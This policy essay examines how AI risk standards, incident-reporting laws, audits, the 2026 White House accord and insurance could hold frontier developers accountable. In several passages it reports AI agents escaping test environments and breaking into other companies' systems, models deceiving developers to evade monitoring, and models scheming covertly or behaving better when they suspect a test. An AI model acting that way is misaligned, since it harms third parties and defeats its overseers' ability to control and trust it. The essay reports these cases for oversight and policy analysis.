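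One argument for such a safe harbour is that companies may do little without one. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) points out that nobody enforces the secure coding standards from NIST and others, so companies do not use them systematically and often skip them on purpose to save money and time. The threat of lawsuits has done little to change this. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software, partly because the standard of care is hard to define. Bambauer and Teplinsky add that a safe harbour tells developers in advance what they have to do and avoids expensive disputes between experts.

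The two sides disagree partly about what companies would do without a safe harbour. Suppose a company with no risk programme causes $2 million of harm a year. A safe harbour persuades it to adopt the framework, and the harm falls to $1 million. But the safe harbour also leaves a company that already runs the test with mixed units no financial reason to continue, and if it stops, its harm rises from $200,000 to $1 million.

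The safe harbour would reduce total harm by $6.4 million a year in a market with two careful companies and eight careless ones, but would increase it by $4.4 million a year if eight were careful and two careless. A safe harbour is therefore easier to justify for small businesses that have never assessed their risks than for frontier developers. Most of the frameworks that frontier developers have published already describe how they decide on a release.

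Some proposals are meant to keep the incentive without protecting mere paperwork. In a paper discussed in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Jim Dempsey proposes basing liability on the product and the safe harbour on the process that produced it. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, which Fryc describes as pending, would shield AI developers from product liability claims only if they had tested and audited their systems in line with "industry best practices". Developers would also have to send the attorney general a data sheet listing foreseeable risks and red-teaming results.

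This would partly solve the problem of companies avoiding tests for legal reasons, since a developer would need test results to get the protection. The chatbot company might well lose that protection for skipping a test that eight competitors run. But it could argue that the test was common but not a best practice, and the parties would again have to hire experts.

A legislator could prevent that argument by naming the test or letting a public official name it. New York's S 1169, another bill in Fryc's survey, would let the attorney general designate standards that count in addition to NIST's framework. For the medicines chatbot, the rule would have to specify how many questions the test needs in each unit, who writes them, and how many wrong doses count as a failure.

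## How to write a practice that can be checked

A legislator who names a practice must also describe it clearly enough for outsiders to tell whether a company followed it. Ideally, two auditors with the same records would reach the same answer. "Report serious incidents promptly" is too vague, because a company could call a three-week delay prompt and nobody could prove it wrong. California and New York have both set reporting deadlines instead, and their laws show what else a drafter has to specify.

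### From "promptly" to a deadline

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal website. New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, allows 72 hours. Both laws require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The deadline means little until the law defines an incident. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

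- Someone gets hold of a model's weights or changes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. An analysis by the California Assembly describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

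Short summaries of the law can mislead. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives "loss of control" as an example of a reportable incident, but the law's definition also requires a death or injury. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report it on that ground.

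The drafter must also decide which event starts a deadline. Suppose a frontier developer's agent leaves its test environment on 1 March and disrupts a hospital's computers for a few hours. An automatic alert goes off that day, but no employee reads it until 10 March. At noon on 12 March, the hospital tells the developer that the disruption injured a patient. On 20 March, an internal committee formally classifies the event as a critical safety incident.

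In California, the report is due on 27 March if the developer discovered the incident when the hospital called. The developer might argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee decided, which would give it until 4 April. New York leaves less room for this argument because its 72 hours run from either a formal determination or the moment the developer learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. On the natural reading, the 72 hours start at whichever comes first, so the report is due at noon on 15 March.

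Neither deadline works well for the alert that nobody read for nine days. A developer that ignores its alerts may discover nothing and so have nothing to report. A drafter could close this gap by adding a second duty, such as requiring an employee to read every high-priority alert within 24 hours.

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that New York's go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts California's reports from the state's public records law, so other hospitals might never hear about the accident from them. The Office of Emergency Services must still send legislators an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's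 *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Finally, somebody has to be able to prove that the developer met the deadline. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The developer's own records would help, but only if the rule specifies which ones to keep. A more complete version could read:

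> The head of security must report to the state office each time a model, without instruction, enters a computer system the developer does not control. The report is due 72 hours after any employee first has reason to believe this has happened. For five years, the developer must keep the original alert, a record of who opened it and when, the state's receipt, and a signed reason for each alert it decided not to report.

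An auditor could pick 50 alerts at random and compare the times. If the clause included a penalty, it would answer all five questions used earlier to find the gaps in NIST's framework.

### Choosing the number

Whether 15 days or 72 hours is better depends on how the state wants to use the report. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) wants policymakers to tie reporting duties to public purposes. Fifteen days is too long if the purpose is to warn other hospitals, but 72 hours is probably too short to find out why the agent escaped, because the engineers may still be going through the logs. A rule can serve both purposes by requiring a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account a month later.

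A number in a statute may also have no effect for years. In 2022, Congress passed a law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransomware payment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to write a rule to put the law into effect and missed the statutory deadline for doing so. In July, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) reported that the agency expected to finish by September. In November, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review.

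### Where the method stalls

New York's law also states a much vaguer aim. In the statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Risk frameworks often express the same idea as a duty to apply appropriate safeguards.

A drafter can begin to rewrite this duty in the same way as the duty to report. They can make the head of security responsible for it and set a fine or a delayed release as the penalty for a developer that fails to meet it. They can replace "safeguards" with a list of specific measures, such as limits on access, monitoring and a way to shut the model down.

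Suppose the drafter requires the safeguards to stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a test. Red-teaming results depend on who does the testing and how long they have, so the same model could score 99 per cent with one team and 80 per cent with another. If the drafter asks for "suitably skilled" testers, the rule is vague again.

Choosing the pass mark is harder still. A pass mark for safeguards needs a link to actual harm, and nobody knows how many more people would get hurt at 98 per cent than at 99. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the science of measuring AI safety is "still relatively immature". A reporting deadline is easier to set because the choice between 72 hours and 80 makes little difference to safety, so a legislature can pick a round number and developers can plan around it.

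A drafter can make part of a duty checkable by replacing an adjective such as "adequate" with specific acts. For example, the duty could require people from outside the company to test the safeguards before release, the developer to record every weakness they find, and a named executive to sign a reason for accepting each one that remains. An auditor can check all three acts, although a developer could do them all and still have weak safeguards.

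Another option is to make the developer state what its safeguards achieve and then hold it to that. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case, and the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering it. This definition can cover accidents nobody has imagined. But this approach would again reward a developer for promising little, so a regulator would have to require some minimum claims.

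Where neither approach works, the drafter can at least say so. Abbate and Lekas, commenting for a software trade association on an earlier NIST draft about misuse, complained that many of its practices were "aspirational rather than actionable" because no technical guidance existed for them. They wanted NIST to label the practices that depend on future research. Such labels would help a court, since a developer has a much better excuse for omitting something that nobody yet knows how to do. But developers' associations shouldn't assign the labels, because their members would benefit from having many practices labeled as dependent on future research.

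### The Berkeley profile and the Frontier Model Forum

The University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for the largest models and marks nine steps as minimum expectations. Even a short list of steps that everyone should take improves on NIST's optional subcategories. An auditor can check whether a developer used red teams, tracked risks that it couldn't yet measure and went through the nine steps again before deciding to release a model.

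Some of the nine steps leave the decision to the developer. One is to set "risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks", and another is to apply controls "as appropriate", such as independent auditing and staged release. A developer could release its model in stages, skip the audit and claim to have met the minimum. The profile also recommends documenting the options considered and the reasons for each choice, so an auditor could at least ask to see the developer's reasons for skipping the audit.

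The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging ways of finding out whether a model could, for instance, help someone develop a biological weapon. It starts from what companies do, so it is better evidence of custom than the Berkeley profile, which is closer to best practice. But it describes the field as a whole, not any single organisation's methods, so a lawyer couldn't use it to show that seven out of ten developers ran a particular assessment.

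Developers also exchange information through the Forum. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this continuous exchange from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. A drafter should make the same distinction, because otherwise a developer that had told its competitors about an escaped agent might argue that it had already reported the incident.

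### Ten practices for escaped agents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) responded to the summer's escapes by publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. NIST took part through its centre for AI standards. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

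The agencies' most useful contribution may be their definition of a "control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent that broke into another company without injuring anyone would count as a control incident, although California might not require a report. If a stranger had tricked the agent into the break-in, it would not count, because the agencies treat the agent as having followed an instruction.

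Even this definition isn't entirely consistent. The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", while the document also includes incidents that stay inside the developer's own systems. Anyone who writes the definition into a contract should copy it from the document. The word "significant" also needs a threshold, because the agencies tell each organisation to set its own severity scores and list a common scoring method as future work.

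The individual items differ in how much an auditor could do with them.

| Item | What an auditor could check | What the item's wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit agents' access to what their tasks require | Whether each agent has a written list of permissions | Which permissions a task requires |
| Build ways to stop an agent rapidly | Whether they work in a trial | How many seconds count as rapid |
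| Test the controls before using them | Dated test results | What result is good enough |
| Run drills for incidents | Records of each drill | How often to hold them |
| Create a channel for reports from outsiders | Whether a trial message gets an answer | How soon someone must answer |

Most of these gaps are easy to fill. OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a research job shows that a developer can put a number on "rapidly", and a company could promise to hold drills every three months and answer outsiders within a day. It is much harder to decide what result is good enough in a test of the controls, for the same reasons as with "appropriate safeguards".

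Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want developers to work with independent outside auditors, and want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after hearing about the risks. An auditor could check the second recommendation by comparing the date of the executives' briefing with the date the project restarted.

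### The British and American work on testing

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) four days before Johnson's article. In it, the institute sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and is particularly concerned about risks that emerge while a model is still in development. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements", but hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. A lawyer could cite the paper as evidence of what informed people recommended in October 2026, though a developer could fairly reply that the institute had not presented any of it as a minimum.

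NIST's November draft is about uplift, or how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. It is an initial public draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, so an expert witness shouldn't present it as a settled method yet.

A shared method would still be useful. In the earlier example of critical tiers, a twofold and a fivefold increase in beginners' success are comparable only if the two companies test similar people for a similar time. If one company recruits biology students for a day and the other recruits office workers for a week, identical results could mean different things. Once the tests match, a regulator can see that the fivefold tier is more lenient, though it still has to decide whether twofold is strict enough.

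International work is at a similar stage. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on evaluation in July.

### Who should draft

Developers know most about what is feasible, but they also gain most from a lenient rule. One response is to have other groups help write it. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, invites industry, government, academics and civil society to write a consensus framework for frontier AI. But an open invitation doesn't guarantee a balanced committee, because a large company can pay several employees to attend meetings for years and a small charity usually can't.

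Another response is to let a regulator decide after listening to industry, as ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes. Under the more detailed plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), accredited private verifiers would also contribute what they learn to the next round of standards. This would give the regulator a source of technical knowledge besides the developers, although the verifiers might hesitate to criticise companies that choose whether to hire them. The plan partly addresses this by having the government assign some audits.

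Different parts of a rule may suit different drafters. Engineers from several developers are well placed to describe how to run a test, and outside researchers can check whether the method favours anyone. A legislature or regulator should decide how much risk the public bears, because that is a value judgement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps.

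### When to revise a rule and when to wait

The Berkeley profile shows how quickly a careful document can fall behind. It first appeared in 2023. Barrett and colleagues updated it in January 2025, adding material on models that hide their abilities during tests but leaving AI agents for a future version. About 18 months later, agents were escaping from test environments and breaking into other companies.

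Revision is easier if the drafter puts the duty in the statute and the details in a regulation. New York's new office can use its rulemaking power for this. In California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to key definitions. ARI's federal plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would force a debate about the whole system, but nine years is far too long to wait to update a test. Test methods and pass marks probably need a review every year and after any serious incident they failed to prevent.

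Some rules are better left loose for a while. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests. There is too much data for people to read. Suppose a regulator had made this practice a rule in the spring of 2026, requiring an AI monitor for every test and nothing more. Developers would have complied with the rule throughout the summer of escapes. When the federal agencies warned in October against relying on AI systems alone, a developer could have cited the rule as proof that a monitor was enough.

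Before requiring a specific practice, a drafter can ask whether the rule would prohibit better methods or let a company use compliance to excuse a poor one. A reporting deadline avoids both problems because it doesn't tell engineers how to build anything. A rule that prescribes one kind of monitor could cause either, but it would do less damage if it let developers use another method after proving it at least as effective, and if it stated that compliance was only a minimum.

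There is also a case for fixing the reporting rules first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about risks before legislators commit to stricter policies. If every developer had to report control incidents under one definition, a regulator could eventually compare the incident rates of companies with different safeguards. That would give it a better basis for a pass mark than anyone has now. California's narrow definition will produce much less of this evidence because it leaves out most incidents that hurt nobody.

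### Why a secret framework cannot guide outsiders

People can check conduct against a rule only if they can read the rule. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, 2026). Participating companies may know what it contains. A developer that has not seen it can't use it to plan tests, an auditor can't compare anyone's conduct with it, and an injured person's lawyer can't show a jury which step the developer left out. A company that says it "passed the White House framework" is asking the public to trust a result without knowing what the test was.

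An executive order from June sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. If a model meets a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for access up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

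Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models on the exact questions if they became public, and some questions might help attackers. But the government could still publish the kinds of ability it tests, who decides and what follows from each result, while keeping the questions and the most sensitive thresholds classified. A driving examiner can similarly keep the route secret while learners know which skills the test covers, how many errors are allowed and what happens if they fail.

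The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess models against the classified standard. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Using these centres would make the results more credible, but a developer outside the programme still wouldn't know what it had to do to pass.

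## How to audit a developer without agreed criteria

Most people who rely on a developer's safeguards will never see them, so they depend on an auditor who has seen them. An audit has six requirements, which the company with the medicines chatbot can illustrate.

- The auditor needs criteria, such as the pass mark of 97 per cent.
- The scope has to be clear: which models, departments and months the auditor will examine.
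- The auditor needs access to the model, the test records and the staff, including things the company would rather not show.
- The evidence has to be strong enough for the conclusion. Reading that the model scored 98 per cent is weak evidence, and rerunning the 500 questions is much stronger.
- The auditor must be competent and independent. Whoever wrote the dosing test shouldn't audit it.
- The report has to state its limits. If the auditor never looked at doses for children, readers need to know.

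### What an auditor of accounts can rely on

Financial auditors work with two sets of rules. Accounting rules supply the criteria. Suppose a company sells a three-year subscription for $36,000 and is paid in full in January. It can normally count only $12,000 as revenue in the first year. If it counts the full $36,000, the auditor can call this wrong even if it follows the company's own policy. Auditing rules cover the auditor's conduct, including how much evidence to collect and which ties to the client are forbidden.

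Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. A committee of independent directors now has to choose the auditor at American listed companies.

When accountants examine something other than financial statements, American professional standards say they should give an opinion only if the criteria are relevant, objective, measurable, complete and available to readers. A criterion such as "appropriate safeguards" would not qualify. When suitable criteria are missing, an accountant can carry out agreed procedures and report the results without giving an opinion. An AI auditor could do the same. For example, the auditor could report that an agent escaped from its test environment in 3 of 100 attempts, which is useful to know even if nobody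 has decided how many escapes are too many.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

Six companies have promised to hire an auditor although AI has no equivalent of accounting rules. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

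1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

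The accord had no dates until the White House announced some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the client has those standards, and has no deadline for finishing.

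The December announcement also made the auditor's job less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". But under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". An auditor who monitored models every day would be running one of those controls and would later have to assess their own work.

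webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the text almost clause by clause, under a different title, *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The terms are much looser than those for a listed company's accounts.

| Question | Accounts of an American listed company | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | An independent accounting board that the securities regulator recognises | Each company for its internal standards; the six together for shared ones |
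| Who picks the auditor? | A committee of independent directors | The company, with no rule on who in the company decides |
| Who sees the report? | Anyone | The board committee; no duty to show anyone else |
| What happens on failure? | The regulator can act and investors can sue | The company should fix the problem; no penalty |

The companies may eventually hand the shared standards to a separate body. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came up with the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Authority writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, but it answers to a government regulator.

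The signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence. This seems unlikely to work if only the board reads the report, because a hospital choosing a model would learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor found.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. His AI task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord sets no consequence for such a failure. A company that lied about being audited might face a claim under other laws for deceiving customers or investors. The signatories accept that legislation may follow, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

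### How two companies can keep the same promise

Suppose two frontier developers each receive 10,000 security alerts a year, and employees at each company never open 2 per cent of them.

Company A's internal standard requires an employee to open every alert within 24 hours. Its board committee chooses an auditor with no other ties to the company and gives them the complete log, including alerts from training. The auditor draws 150 alerts at random. There is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them is unopened, in which case the auditor will report that the control has failed.

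Company B's standard requires staff to review alerts "as appropriate". Its managers hire the firm that helped design the alert system, limit the audit to products already on sale and provide ten alerts. Even if those ten are a random sample, the firm has only an 18 per cent chance of finding an unopened one. If it does, the standard gives it no clear reason to call this a failure, so Company B will probably get a clean report.

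Both companies can claim to have kept their promise, and the one with the stricter audit looks worse. Desai (2026) makes the same criticism in *Schellman CEO*, arguing that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they begin, use defined criteria and let an independent reviewer check their work.

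Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it customers and keep out cheaper rivals. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another commentary by an auditor, openly acknowledges this motive and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The criticism is still sound, because anyone can read the accord and confirm that the definitions are missing.

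### Whether the policy itself is good enough

Better auditors would not fully solve the problem, because even a brilliant and honest auditor would have to measure Company B against "as appropriate". Checking whether a company followed its policy is different from judging whether the policy is good enough, and a reader should find out which the auditor did. Under the accord, "operating as intended" most naturally means as the company intended, so the auditor can complete the audit without commenting on the policy.

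According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. The state's law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of compliance will largely check whether each developer has kept its own promises, however vague they are.

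An auditor who wants to judge the policy itself can compare it with competitors' policies, ask for the evidence behind each number, or test the safeguard directly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a direct test with OpenAI. Their 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, examines training meant to stop models from secretly working against the people they serve. With the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests.

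A measured rate of 0.4 per cent is far better evidence than a policy document, but no rule settles whether that rate is low enough. The researchers found that the models behaved better when they identified a situation as a possible test, so the rate in real use could be higher. Because OpenAI staff helped write the paper, a court would probably treat it as joint research rather than an independent audit.

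### Access and independence

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it follows its safety commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The terms of embedded assessments vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, with limits on what it may see. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards during training, testing and use by staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce will assess how good those tests are,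 so its work goes beyond checking compliance.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of assessors. He also thinks OpenAI is plausibly right that the pilot fulfils its commitments under the accord. If so, a company can satisfy the accord while giving assessors considerably less access than an employee has.

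An assessor with limited access may be unable to reach a conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. But Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. If it reports that it couldn't reach a conclusion because it was denied certain records, readers will at least know that the pilot didn't clear the models.

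Independence is harder to arrange, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know one another. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet accountants' independence rules, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports the opposite criticism, that some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes.

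METR's disclosure of its ties helps readers decide how much weight to give its findings, but it does not remove those ties. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning the evaluator and guaranteeing access, so that the developer could not end the arrangement after an unfavorable report.

Traditional audit firms have stricter independence rules but often know less about AI. Desai argues that an audit needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. The evaluators' methods are also immature. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science, and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) finds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

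### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

A new commercial service tries to combine the two. SOC 2 is a common type of report in which an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' systems and data. The accountant uses criteria from the AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants. In the more demanding version, the accountant checks whether the controls worked over several months, not just whether they existed on one day.

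The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up, has a certification standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the agents and a retest every quarter.

Suppose the medicines chatbot becomes an agent that can also order prescriptions. The SOC 2 report could cover who can change its software, while the AIUC-1 tests could include attempts to trick it into ordering the wrong drug. Quarterly retests matter because earlier results may not apply to a new model. Such testing is closer to a check on the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers the management system.

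A buyer of a certified AI agent should still ask which attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded and how many the standard allows. The certificate also provides little evidence about how a frontier developer contains its models during training.

### How insurers could make a standard stick

AIUC's interest in certificates comes from its insurance business. A certifier normally loses little if a certified product hurts someone, but an insurer has to pay the claim, so it has a reason to ask for a strict standard.

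Electricity provides a precedent. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage its new hazards. They want insurers to treat AI standards in a similar way, as a factor in the premium and possibly as a minimum condition of cover. (Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from this, although the contributors also include people from other insurers, universities and AI developers.)

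The test with doses in both pounds and kilograms shows how this might work. It costs the chatbot company $300,000 a year. If the company doesn't run it, its insurer would expect to pay injured families $600,000 a year under ordinary negligence law. If the insurer adds a quarter for its own costs, it will charge $750,000 a year for that risk, and it can waive the charge for a company that proves it ran the test. Running the test then saves the company a net $450,000 a year. The insurer could also refuse to cover a company without a recent test report. If it does, and hospitals buy only from insured suppliers, the test becomes compulsory in practice without any new law.

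The incentive depends on the liability rules, however. If a safe harbour prevented the families from suing, the insurer would have nothing to pay and no reason to care about the test.

It also depends on insurers pricing the risk. Trout and colleagues write that most AI agent risk is now under "silent coverage", meaning older policies cover it without mentioning it or charging for it. A careless company may therefore pay the same premium as a careful one. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, and a company without cover has no premium to reduce.

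Insurers normally set prices by studying past losses, but those records go out of date quickly for AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length grows about 500-fold in three years, so a claim from 2023 is a poor guide to one in 2026. They suggest using test scores to fill in some of the missing data, much as insurers use simulated break-ins to assess cybersecurity. But a model that behaves better in tests than in actual use would look cheaper to insure than it is.

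Insurers also need risks that are largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the accidents are independent, a reserve of $200 million will cover the claims in more than 99 per cent of years. If all 1,000 companies instead use the same underlying model, and a fault in it has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing all 1,000 claims at once, the average annual loss is still $100 million. But a year in which the fault occurs costs $10 billion, 50 times the reserve.

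Real portfolios lie in between, but Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses from failures of these upstream models. That exclusion would protect insurers but remove their reason to inspect the frontier developers whose models others depend on.

Proposals for the largest disasters include government support and a mutual insurer for frontier developers. In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so each developer would have a financial reason to object to another's weak precautions. American nuclear operators already have such a mutual, which bases its premiums partly on inspections by an industry safety institute.
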